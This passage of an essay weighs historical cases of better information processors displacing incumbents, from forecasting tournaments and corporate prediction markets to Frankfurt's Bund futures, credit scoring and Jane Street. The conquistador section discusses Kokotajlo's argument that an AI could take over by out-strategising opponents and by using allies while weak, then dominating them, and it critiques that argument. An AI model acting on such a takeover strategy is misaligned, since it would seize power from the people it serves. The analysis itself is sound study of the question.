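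The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that over the first two years the project's best method beat the other teams by 40% and a control group by 60%. The control group's forecast was the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone. IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The government's own case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts Good Judgment's final margin over the benchmark at more than 70%, compared with a target of 50%.

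The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, so the researchers could estimate where the improvement came from. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave roughly 10%. An hour of training in avoiding common biases gave another 10%. Working in teams or markets gave about 10% over working alone. The largest gain, 35%, came from the formula that combined the forecasts.

The formula gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the result away from 50%, so an average of 70% might become 90%. This makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. When ten forecasters each have a separate clue that points to 70%, the ten clues together justify more confidence than any one does.

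Good Judgment also put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called "superforecasters", into elite teams. They kept beating the average, although some experts had predicted that they were merely lucky and would fall back toward it. In the second year they beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth. Volunteers received only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, yet many spent dozens of hours a week forecasting.

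### Whether amateurs beat analysts who had secrets

The tournament is best known for the claim that its top forecasters were about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. David Ignatius reported this in the Washington Post in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. Tetlock has made a slightly different claim, that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts by "25 or 30 percent".

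The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's manager for the program, and his colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts with the analysts' market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that this method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. They have no data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. They also don't know where Ignatius got his figure, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when he wrote.

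The comparison also didn't separate the forecasters' skill from the method used to combine their forecasts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by the research consultancy Arb, technicalities (a pseudonym) and Yagudin point out that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The project's researchers also chose the best-performing formula for combining forecasts after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

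The best reading is that volunteers using public news roughly matched analysts with classified information when both groups used a market, and that applying a better formula to the volunteers' forecasts then put them well ahead. That is impressive, but the agencies could have applied the same formula to their own analysts' forecasts, so the tournament is stronger evidence that the method works than that amateurs forecast better than analysts.

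### The market inside the intelligence agencies

The analysts' market in that comparison opened in 2010 on a classified network. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts.

In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared this market with the reports that agencies normally produce. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that gave the joint judgment of leading analysts. The reports rarely gave numbers and instead used phrases like "we cannot rule out", so five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42. When the five analysts allowed for news that had appeared since publication, the reports still missed by 39 points.

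This is weaker evidence for the market than it looks. The readers had written down their own forecasts before they read the reports, and the psychologist David Mandel found that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also made the reports look more accurate. The correlation was 0.98, though with only five readers. He also found that the readers' individual forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, so the study can't show that a crowd was necessary.

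Even a careful reader can learn little from a vague report. Two or more readers judged the same passage in 83 cases, and in 22 of those their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. A policymaker could take a passage to mean "likely" while a colleague took it to mean "unlikely", without either realizing they disagreed.

### Why the agencies let it go

Funding for the market ran out in 2020. One official estimated that its forecasts had appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, had run the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided their job was research, not running a permanent service. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt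 to put the tournament's style of forecast into a report.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. They sorted the answers into five explanations, and an answer could count toward more than one:

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
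| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The tools were hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't trust methods they couldn't follow | 8% |

One official explained the first problem by saying that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Another suggested that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. A third had assumed that the people using the market were bored and had no real work to do.

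The interviewees mostly had some connection to forecasting projects, so they may have been too ready to blame the agencies rather than the tool. But other researchers describe similar attitudes. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found that many people in the agencies were resistant to scientific measurement of their forecasts. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the agencies don't systematically check how accurate their estimates are. Without such checks, an agency can't tell whether a market would reduce its errors.

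Thousands of analysts used the market for a decade, but it had little effect on the reports that reached policymakers. Nobody was required to read its forecasts, so there was no need to oppose it.

### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Companies should find it easier to use such forecasts, since a wrong sales estimate costs them money. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three of the largest corporate markets. One was at Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials, which their 2015 journal version calls only "Firm X".

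| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period studied | 2005 to 2007 | 2010 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Demand, deadlines and product quality | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Economic figures, prices and politics |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The Ford result is the most interesting because the market competed with specialists whose sales forecasts helped the company plan production. At Google and Koch, the expert forecasts were only the ranges or thresholds someone chose when setting up each question, so those experts may not have tried as hard. The Ford result is also the least certain. The comparison covered six vehicle models for 13 weeks, and if the market had been no better than the specialists, a gap that large would still have occurred by chance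 about one time in ten.

The gain also looks larger in squared errors than it would to a manager. If the squared error falls by 26%, the typical error falls by only about 14%, so a forecast that used to miss by 1,000 trucks would now miss by about 860. At Koch, the typical error fell by 4% or 5%.

Traders in Google's markets were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, and the people working on a project, along with their friends, were especially likely to bet on good news. Other experienced employees profited by betting against them, and the optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Ford's market on new features did badly, overrating features that employees felt lukewarm about, and Ford changed the market's format after two weeks.

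At least one Google executive took the forecasts seriously. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior leader for a new project, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. The executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers then changed their plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four unnamed companies where senior management shut down or limited a market after it predicted trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. Google, Ford and Koch also eventually discontinued the markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, although Google had started a new one by the end of 2021 (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*).

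### Three explanations for the neglect

Managers may not want everyone to see the odds. The best evidence is the four closures, each of which came just after the market had produced an unwelcome warning. The managers may have had legitimate reasons. A price that shows a product is failing can demoralize the people working on it. At a public company it can also count as inside information, which is why Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue. In the intelligence agencies, though, fear of exposure seems to have mattered less than indifference. Their market lasted ten years, and managers who feared it would probably have closed it sooner.

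Another possible explanation is that the forecasts didn't bear on decisions anyone was making. One official told Samotin and colleagues that important choices rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, though some do. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $10 million, and leaving the staff there during a coup would do $30 million of harm. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a coup is above one in three, so the difference between 20% and 40% determines whether to evacuate. If the harm would be $100 million, the threshold is 10% and the staff should leave either way. A more accurate forecast is valuable only when it could move someone's estimate across such a threshold, and the people who wrote the questions often chose them because they were easy to score. This explanation fits the intelligence agencies well, but not Ford, which needed a sales forecast every week.

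The gain may also have been too small to bother with. This explanation is plausible for Koch and possible for Ford, where a modest improvement had to justify the time of hundreds of employees. It is less convincing for the intelligence agencies, because a 35% improvement on questions about war and political upheaval could be worth a great deal, and the volunteers who produced it cost almost nothing. But nobody showed officials a decision that the market had improved. One interviewee thought a few such stories would do more to spread the market's use than any rigorous study of its accuracy.

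Forecasting is better evidence for the historical argument than Soviet planning, because the forecasters did have better information and the institutions had a chance to see that. But the forecasters were offering advice, mostly to people who had not asked for it, and were not trying to displace anyone.

### Public markets and AI forecasters

Prediction markets have had far more success with the public. In 2024 the American exchange Kalshi won a court case that let it offer contracts on elections over the federal regulator's objections. Its rival Polymarket, which had shut out American customers after a 2022 settlement with the same regulator, received permission to return in late 2025. Several states regard the exchanges' sports contracts as unlicensed gambling and have tried to stop them.

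Polymarket and Kalshi handle more money than smaller prediction markets but are not clearly more accurate. Hypermind, a company that has run prediction markets since 2014, reviewed 1,141 of its own markets and found them about as accurate as those two (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*). In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters predicted central bank decisions better than Polymarket did. Hypermind and Good Judgment both sell forecasts, so they have an interest in these results.

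AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that tests language models and people on the same questions, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models have improved greatly since that test and may have already passed them. They can also answer thousands of questions a day, whereas four of the five teams in the IARPA tournament had trouble keeping enough volunteers.

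Some institutions do act on crowd forecasts, mostly in small ways. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a built-in vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier after employees bet against them. Good Judgment and the forecasting site Metaculus provide forecasts to companies and public agencies, and British intelligence has had its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. In all these cases, the forecasters supply probabilities, and the officials or managers who receive them make the decisions.

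## Cases where the better information processor won

Most of the challengers described so far displaced nobody, but a list of failures can't show how often challengers fail. Anyone who studies only failures may also mistake their causes. For example, Kantorovich's opponents distrusted his methods, but if the people who lost to successful challengers were just as distrustful, distrust doesn't explain his defeat.

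We can't calculate a success rate from the winning cases either, because they were also chosen for their outcome, but we can compare them with the other cases to see what differed. London's futures traders, American loan officers and the trading desks of large banks all lost business to rivals that handled information better or more cheaply. The Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the 16th century are a more doubtful example, but forecasters of AI often cite them.

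### How Frankfurt took German bond futures from London

A Bund future is a contract to deliver, on a set date, German government bonds with about ten years left to run. In the 1990s it was the most heavily traded bond contract in Europe. The London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE) introduced it in 1988, and its traders made deals by shouting in a pit. In 1990 a group of German banks founded an exchange in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse, which soon offered an almost identical contract on computer screens. The Frankfurt exchange later merged with a Swiss one and took the name Eurex.

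London kept most of the trade for years and then lost all of it within months. The shares here come from Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, from Breedon and Holland (1997), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, and from Verity (1998), in *Liffe still losing ground to rival*:

| Date | London | Frankfurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 76% | 24% |
| January 1996 | 72% | 28% |
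| January 1997 | about 65% | about 35% |
| December 1997 | 60% | 40% |
| March 1998 | about 30% | about 70% |
| April 1998 | 19% | 81% |
| July 1998 | under 5% | over 95% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The collapse was so fast because traders want to be where other traders are. In a busy market, they can fill a large order without moving the price much. Each trader who leaves slightly raises the cost of trading in the old market and slightly lowers it in the new one.

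An invented example shows how a small price cut can tip such a market. Suppose that poor liquidity costs a trader $2 per contract divided by the exchange's share of trading. An exchange with half the market then costs $4 per contract, and one with 40% costs $5. The challenger also charges lower fees than the incumbent. The last two columns show how much a trader saves by using the challenger:

| Challenger's share | Saving if its fee is $1 lower | Saving if its fee is $2 lower |
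| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −$2.81 | −$1.81 |
| 40% | −$0.67 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $2.67 | $3.67 |

When the challenger has a 40% share, traders are still better off with the incumbent at the first fee gap, so they stay. The second gap makes the challenger 33 cents cheaper, and traders begin to move. Each move increases the saving, so traders keep switching until the incumbent has no business left. The same fee cut would have failed if the challenger's share had been 30%.

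Something similar happened in January 1998. Pirrong estimates that in October 1997 a trade of 100 contracts still cost about $4 less per contract in London. By November Frankfurt's liquidity had improved enough to make it about 15 cents cheaper. On January 1 Frankfurt abolished several membership charges and capped each user's trading fees, so that medium and large traders paid nothing for an extra trade. For them the advantage rose to about 50 cents. Frankfurt's share jumped by 17 percentage points that month. London didn't cut its own fees until March 27, when it had already lost most of the market. Pirrong warns that his method probably overstates the cost differences on large trades, but the timing of the jump supports his explanation.

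He also quotes a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on how incumbents lose such contests: "At 45 percent you've already lost."

A low fee can't explain how Frankfurt first reached a 40% share, since its poor liquidity should have kept traders away. German banks owned the exchange and sent it their orders, and in 1997 its German members still did 81% of its trading. Pirrong thinks it highly doubtful that the exchange would have reached a workable size without the banks. Frankfurt also put its screens in London in 1996 and, once the American futures regulator agreed, in the United States in 1997.

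London made its own position worse. Euromoney blamed complacency after 16 years of success, and a membership structure that slowed change. In May 1998 a spokesperson for the exchange was still defending pit trading, telling Verity that no electronic system could handle the exchange's more complex interest rate contracts. Later that year The Independent reported that London planned its own electronic system.

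Whether Frankfurt processed information better depends on what counts as information processing. It had no clear lead in finding the right price. Breedon and Holland studied trading in spring 1995 and found that the two markets contributed about equally to price formation and cost about the same to trade in, before fees. When prices were volatile, business tended to move to the London floor. But Frankfurt matched orders much more cheaply. Price Waterhouse, an accounting firm, estimated that executing a contract on a trading floor cost about three times as much in labor and equipment as executing it electronically.

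The outcome for the Bund contract was *displacement*. The case is good evidence that a cheaper system can take an entire market from a strong incumbent, but it provides little evidence about what better predictions can do.

In 2003 Eurex tried the same thing in Chicago, entering the American market for Treasury bond futures and promising large rebates to its ten biggest customers. The Chicago Board of Trade had learned from London's mistake and cut its fees just before the launch. Eurex had no group of loyal banks in America, and by early 2005 it had won only a trivial share. It had won in Germany with the same kind of technology, so the support of loyal banks and London's slow response must have mattered a great deal there.

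### Credit scoring and the loan officer

Until the last third of the 20th century, an American who wanted a loan usually had to convince a loan officer. The officer read the application and decided from experience, sometimes using the lender's guidelines. *Credit scoring* replaces much of that judgment with a formula. Analysts look at thousands of past loans, find which characteristics went with missed payments, and assign each one points.

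The two methods can lead to different decisions even when they use the same facts. As the Federal Reserve explains, loan officers often required applicants to meet each requirement separately, and could reject someone who failed one without looking at the rest, whereas a credit score lets an applicant's strengths make up for weaknesses.

Suppose a lender's guidelines reject anyone whose debt payments exceed 36% of income. Alma's payments would take 40%, but she has paid every bill on time for 15 years and has saved a large deposit. Bert's would take 35%, but he missed two payments last year and has almost no savings. An officer who looks only at the 36% limit turns Alma away and may well lend to Bert. A formula might start both at 600 points. Alma loses 20 for her debts but gains 60 for her payment record and 40 for her deposit, for a total of 680. Bert loses 10 for his debts and 50 for the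 missed payments, for a total of 540. With a cutoff of 620, only Alma gets the loan.

Credit scores predict who will fall behind on payments. Federal Reserve staff followed the credit records of about 300,000 people from June 2003 to December 2004 for the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). In every major demographic group, people with higher scores were less likely to become seriously delinquent. The scores were not equally accurate for everyone. Recent immigrants, for instance, repaid better than their scores predicted, because their short credit histories made them look like young borrowers.

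Direct comparisons with loan officers are harder to find because lenders adopted scoring decades ago and kept most of their own tests private. One published comparison, reported by Inside Mortgage Finance, found that Freddie Mac's automated system was more predictive and less discriminatory than traditional processing, but Freddie Mac's own researchers wrote the study and had an interest in the result. Still, few lenders would have kept using scores for decades if officers had been clearly better at avoiding bad loans. Scoring also cost less, took less time and treated similar applicants alike, so lenders could have preferred it even if it was only slightly more accurate.

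The law also helped credit scoring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its later amendments forbid lenders to consider race, sex, marital status, national origin or religion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores* notes that the ban covers scoring systems. Although the act didn't require lenders to use a formula, a lender accused of discrimination could show a court exactly which facts its formula used, but not what a loan officer had been thinking. Regulators also wrote rules that recognized statistically sound scoring systems and allowed them to include age to some extent. It is hard to say how much these legal advantages mattered beyond the cost savings.

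For mortgages, the decisive push came from two large buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had created these companies to support home lending, and they bought huge numbers of mortgages from the lenders that made them. Lenders had to meet the companies' standards to sell to them, and many other lenders followed the same standards anyway. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how each company released a program in the mid-1990s that lenders could use to check whether a loan qualified. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used new statistical rules. It rated most applications "accept" or "caution", and a person then had to review those rated "caution". Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first only automated the existing manual rules.

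Lenders were slow to use these programs, even though their largest customers had written them, and complained about fees, equipment and training. In the first half of 1997 the programs handled less than a quarter of eligible loans. Then a wave of homeowners wanted to refinance, and lenders couldn't hire underwriters fast enough. By 2002 automated systems, including some that lenders had built, were processing about two thirds of home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). In 2023 the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac programs alone handled about two thirds.

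Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about two days. The new rules had a larger effect. Manual guidelines usually limited debt payments to 36% of a borrower's income, but Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers with payments as high as 72% if they had other strengths. Lenders that adopted it made 17% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income.

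These loans pushed up house prices. In areas where early users of Loan Prospector had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher, prices had risen an extra 3.9% by 2000. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think the new systems may explain a large share of the national housing boom. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen had earlier found that the technology did not affect house prices. The newer study's estimate for the 1990s is more convincing because it compares lenders that adopted different systems, but extending the estimate to the whole boom requires many more assumptions.

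Credit scoring *displaced* loan officers from decisions they had made for generations. Lenders *absorbed* scoring and kept their customers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gained the most influence, because a change to one program could alter lending standards across the country. Credit scoring is one of the best cases of a better predictor taking over decisions, and the new power went to the institutions that owned the formulas.

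### Trading firms overtake the banks

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 with about 3,500 employees, as Sen (2026) reported for Reuters. That is over $11 million per employee. JPMorgan, the bank with the most trading revenue, made $35.8 billion.

Jane Street is mainly a *market maker*, a firm that offers to buy and sell the same assets all day and earns the difference between its two prices. Suppose a market maker will buy a share at $99.98 and sell it at $100.02. If one customer sells and another buys, it earns 4 cents. But if good news raises the share's value to $100.10 and the market maker is slow to react, a faster trader will buy at $100.02, and the market maker loses 8 cents. A firm that estimates values more accurately and reacts sooner suffers fewer of these losses, so it can offer better prices than its rivals and win more customers.

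This gives a market maker more room to grow than Medallion, whose own trades eroded its profits once the fund grew beyond a certain size. A market maker can offer prices in one market after another, and Jane Street trades shares, bonds, options, commodities and currencies. Jane Street has also taken no outside capital, so it can wait for a position to pay off without worrying that investors will withdraw their money first.

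Jane Street's lead over JPMorgan may not have come entirely from trading, because its revenue includes gains in the value of its stakes in private companies, among them the AI developer Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) also mentions these gains, but neither report gives their size. Gains of $3.8 billion would account for the whole lead. Even without it, Jane Street would stand out among trading firms, because its closest competitors, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, each made about $12 billion.

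Trading firms outside the banks made $114 billion in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026). About $84 billion of it came from trading and investing their own money, and $30 billion from market making. The banks' trading revenue grew by only 13%, but at $260.7 billion it was still more than twice as large.

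The trading firms have become especially strong in trading US government bonds and exchange-traded funds, and in handling small investors' orders. Banks still arrange most of the complicated trades for large institutions, and they earn far more from serving clients. The case therefore counts as *displacement* only in some markets.

Better algorithms are only part of the reason Jane Street's revenue is so high. After the 2008 financial crisis, new regulations limited the risks that banks could take, and specialist firms took over business the banks gave up. Unusually volatile markets have also helped, and analysts can't yet tell whether revenue will stay this high. But every trading firm could benefit from the same rules and volatility, and Jane Street made more than three times as much as the next firm. Its stakes in private companies may explain part of that difference, but a lead in pricing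 and speed is the most plausible explanation for much of the rest.

### India's order against Jane Street

On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four Jane Street companies from India's securities markets without a prior hearing. It accused them of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, and ordered them to deposit ₹4,843.57 crore (about $570 million) in alleged illegal gains. The firm deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the bar, as Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026) reports.

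SEBI's case rests on a difference in size between two connected markets. An option on Bank Nifty pays out according to the level of the index, which depends on the prices of its 12 stocks. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) examines January 17, 2024, when one set of options expired. Trading in the options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the stocks. A firm with enough money could therefore move the index by buying a fairly small amount of stock, and profit from much larger bets on the options.

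SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought bank stocks and futures aggressively, which raised the index, while using options to bet on a fall. The firm then sold the stocks and futures, SEBI says, and the index dropped. From January 2023 to March 2025, the firm made about ₹43,289 crore on index options across all the indices it traded and lost about ₹7,687 crore on stocks and futures. SEBI says that its case depends on the trading patterns and that profits alone are no sign of wrongdoing. It also says that the exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025 and that the firm was still running very large positions in May.

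Jane Street says it was doing ordinary arbitrage. When options imply one price for the index and the stocks imply another, a trader can buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one until the gap closes. A trader doing this expects to lose on one side and gain on the other, so the totals don't show whether Jane Street is right.

In September 2025 the firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, accusing SEBI of bias and of withholding documents (Tiwari, *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*). In particular, it wants an earlier report by SEBI's surveillance department. Jane Street says the department could not establish, for over 90% of the periods it examined, that the firm's trades had moved prices in its favor. A year later the firm told the tribunal that the exchange's surveillance reports had found no manipulation either (Kochuveedan,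 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

SEBI replied that Jane Street already had enough material and should explain its trades instead of asking for more, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). SEBI has refused to identify the traders on the other side of the deals because it doesn't accuse them of anything. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing arguments about the documents on October 21, 2026, and said it would rule later. The tribunal has not decided whether there was any manipulation.

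How to classify Jane Street's success in India depends on whether SEBI is right that much of the profit it challenges came from moving prices, which takes money more than foresight. If Jane Street is right instead, the regulator punished it for pricing options better than everyone else.

Either way, the case shows how much a successful trader depends on permission, because an official with no trading skill could stop the firm in a day. But India was only one of dozens of countries where Jane Street traded, and the firm went on to make $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A regulator with authority over one market can block a firm there but can do little about its strength elsewhere.

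### The conquistadors

All these winners gained customers or money under laws that someone else enforced. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, earlier looked for cases in which a small group took over whole countries. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, draws on three:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people.
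- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at their first meeting and ruled through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 in order to control its trade.

Kokotajlo argues that better weapons can't explain this by themselves. The conquerors had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and gone home. He thinks the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of such conquests and their opponents didn't. He concludes that an AI system might take over without godlike technology, by being somewhat better than its opponents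 at choosing allies and plans.

Disease is the most common objection. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. On this view, the invaders defeated societies that were already collapsing. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three history books. His best reply is Afonso, who succeeded without any epidemic but is also the weakest example of a takeover. Afonso wanted ports rather than empires, and Portugal's superior ships were especially useful for taking them. Both conquests of whole empires happened during epidemics, so disease remains a serious objection.

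Another problem is that Cortés relied on local allies. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so the Spaniards were at most about 1% of the army. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. It would be just as accurate to call the war a revolt that the Spanish joined and led.

But the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, including the allies' land. This supports Kokotajlo's argument, because it shows that a challenger can depend on other people while it is weak and dominate them afterward. The Soviet planners and hospital programmers never got far enough for anyone to learn what they would have done with such help.

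Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes and says that the conquistadors had few failed attempts, but some of the failures were notable. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take the port of Aden in 1513. The successes are still astonishing, but these failures show that skill and weapons of this kind were often not enough.

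The conquests are weak evidence about whether better information brings power. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, far less than the Aztecs did. Kokotajlo guesses that Cortés was more cunning, but nobody can measure that. The conquests are stronger evidence against the belief that a challenger must start with more resources than everyone it wants to rule.

### What the winners had that the losers lacked

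The successful challengers could usually start without the incumbent's cooperation. A bank in Germany could send one order to Frankfurt, and a lender could run one application through Loan Prospector. Glushkov, by contrast, needed the statistical agency's data to build a network that would have weakened the agency.

The winners also had a partner early on that could give them business or soldiers. German banks sent orders to Frankfurt before it was the cheaper place to trade, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided which mortgages they would buy. Jane Street could use its own capital instead. By contrast, the Leeds program had good results, but in most hospitals no senior doctor made time for it.

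A powerful backer wasn't enough, though. McNamara's analysts lost influence after he left office, and Cybersyn, which Allende backed, ended with his government. Frankfurt's success soon stopped depending on the banks that had started it, because every trader who moved there gave the next one a reason to follow. People who switched to the winning systems also tended to gain from it at once. Traders who moved to Frankfurt saved money on each contract, while the Egorov plant nearly lost its bonus because it had saved metal.

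Better information was less common among the winners than any of these features. Credit scoring and Jane Street probably predicted better than their rivals, but Frankfurt had no clear lead in pricing. Kantorovich's cutting plans had a more certain advantage than Frankfurt's screens or Cortés's diplomacy.

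## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Among the cases in the table below, a bigger information advantage did not lead to a bigger victory. The last four rows list the challengers that won. The table leaves out the medical AI systems of 2026 because nobody can yet tell how they will turn out.

| Challenger | Size of the advantage | Quality of the evidence | What it needed from others | Who held the decision rights | Outcome |
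| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantorovich's plans for factories | 5% to 7% in worked examples | Good; anyone could check the arithmetic | Managers willing to change | Plant managers and ministries | Contained |
| Kantorovich's national plan | Unknown | None; never tried | Data and a price reform | Gosplan | Blocked |
| OGAS | Unknown | None; never built | Other agencies' data and 20 billion rubles | Politburo and ministries | Blocked, though ministries absorbed factory systems |
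| Cybersyn | Faster news during a strike | Anecdotal | Government backing | Chile's government | A coup ended it |
| National Resources Planning Board | Better statistics than Congress had | Not measured | Money from Congress | President and Congress | Blocked |
| Pentagon systems analysts | Large on a few questions | Mixed | A secretary who listened | Secretary, president and Congress | Absorbed |
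| Leeds program | 12 points over senior doctors at first, little or none later | Good; several trials | Careful examinations and clerical help | Consultants | Contained |
| MYCIN | Two ratings out of 80 | Ten cases on paper | Doctors' time and laboratory data | Doctors | Never reached the wards |
| XCON | $25 million to $40 million a year in savings | Unaudited estimates | Experts' knowledge and correct orders | Digital's managers | Absorbed |
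| Authorizer's Assistant | The work of 700 employees | A press report | Staff to maintain the rules | American Express's managers | Absorbed |
| Medallion | 66% a year before fees | Good; three decades of returns | Cheap loans | Its owners | Contained |
| Long-Term Capital Management | Probably modest | Poor; a few good years | Patient lenders | Its partners, while lenders agreed | Collapsed, and 14 firms took it over |
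| Policy Analysis Market | Unknown | None; never opened | Political support | Pentagon and Congress | Blocked |
| Forecasters for US intelligence | Up to 35% lower error | Fairly good; 139 questions | Officials willing to use the forecasts | Agencies and policymakers | Contained |
| Markets at Google, Ford and Koch | 8% to 27% lower squared error | Fair, but uncertain at Ford | Managers' attention | Managers | Contained, then closed |
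| Frankfurt exchange | Cheaper trading, no clear lead in pricing | Fairly good | Orders from German banks | Each trader | Displacement |
| Credit scoring | Probably more accurate, clearly cheaper | Few public comparisons | Loan records and two large mortgage buyers | Lenders | Displaced loan officers; lenders absorbed it |
| Jane Street | Unknown, but three times the next trading firm's revenue | Indirect | Regulators' permission | The firm itself | Displacement in some markets |
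| Conquistadors | Unknown | None | Local allies | Local rulers | Displacement |

Kantorovich's factory plans, Medallion and the volunteer forecasters had the clearest leads, and all three outcomes were *contained*. None of the winners had an equally well-documented lead in prediction. Secrecy may partly explain this, since a lender or trading firm with a good formula has little reason to publish it.

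### Why challengers stalled

Five mechanisms recur among the challengers that displaced nobody:

- Many depended on the incumbent's consent, data or money. Glushkov needed figures from the agency that his network would have weakened, and the Leeds program needed consultants to make time for it.
- Some had a narrow scope. XCON could fit parts into a VAX but couldn't tell Digital whether customers would still want one.
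- Profitable growth had a limit for Medallion, whose own trades moved prices against it.
- Other people imitated the method. The armed services learned cost-effectiveness analysis and used it to defend the weapons they wanted, and rival traders copied LTCM's positions.
- Incumbents had aims other than accuracy. The Egorov plant had a scrap quota to meet, and senators objected to bets on assassinations however good the forecasts might be.

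These may not be the causes of failure, because the winners may have faced them too. Geddes (1990) gives an example from political science in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments controlled the unions, and many scholars concluded that controlling labor helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries on how much they repressed labor and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. The scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but only 7% across the developing world, where the more repressive countries, if anything, grew slightly more slowly.

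Narrow scope doesn't distinguish the winners from the losers either, because Frankfurt won with a single contract and a credit score answers a single question. Having aims other than accuracy doesn't either, since German banks' loyalty to their own exchange helped Frankfurt win. Whether imitating a rival works seems to depend on timing, because Chicago cut its fees early enough to keep its market and London didn't.

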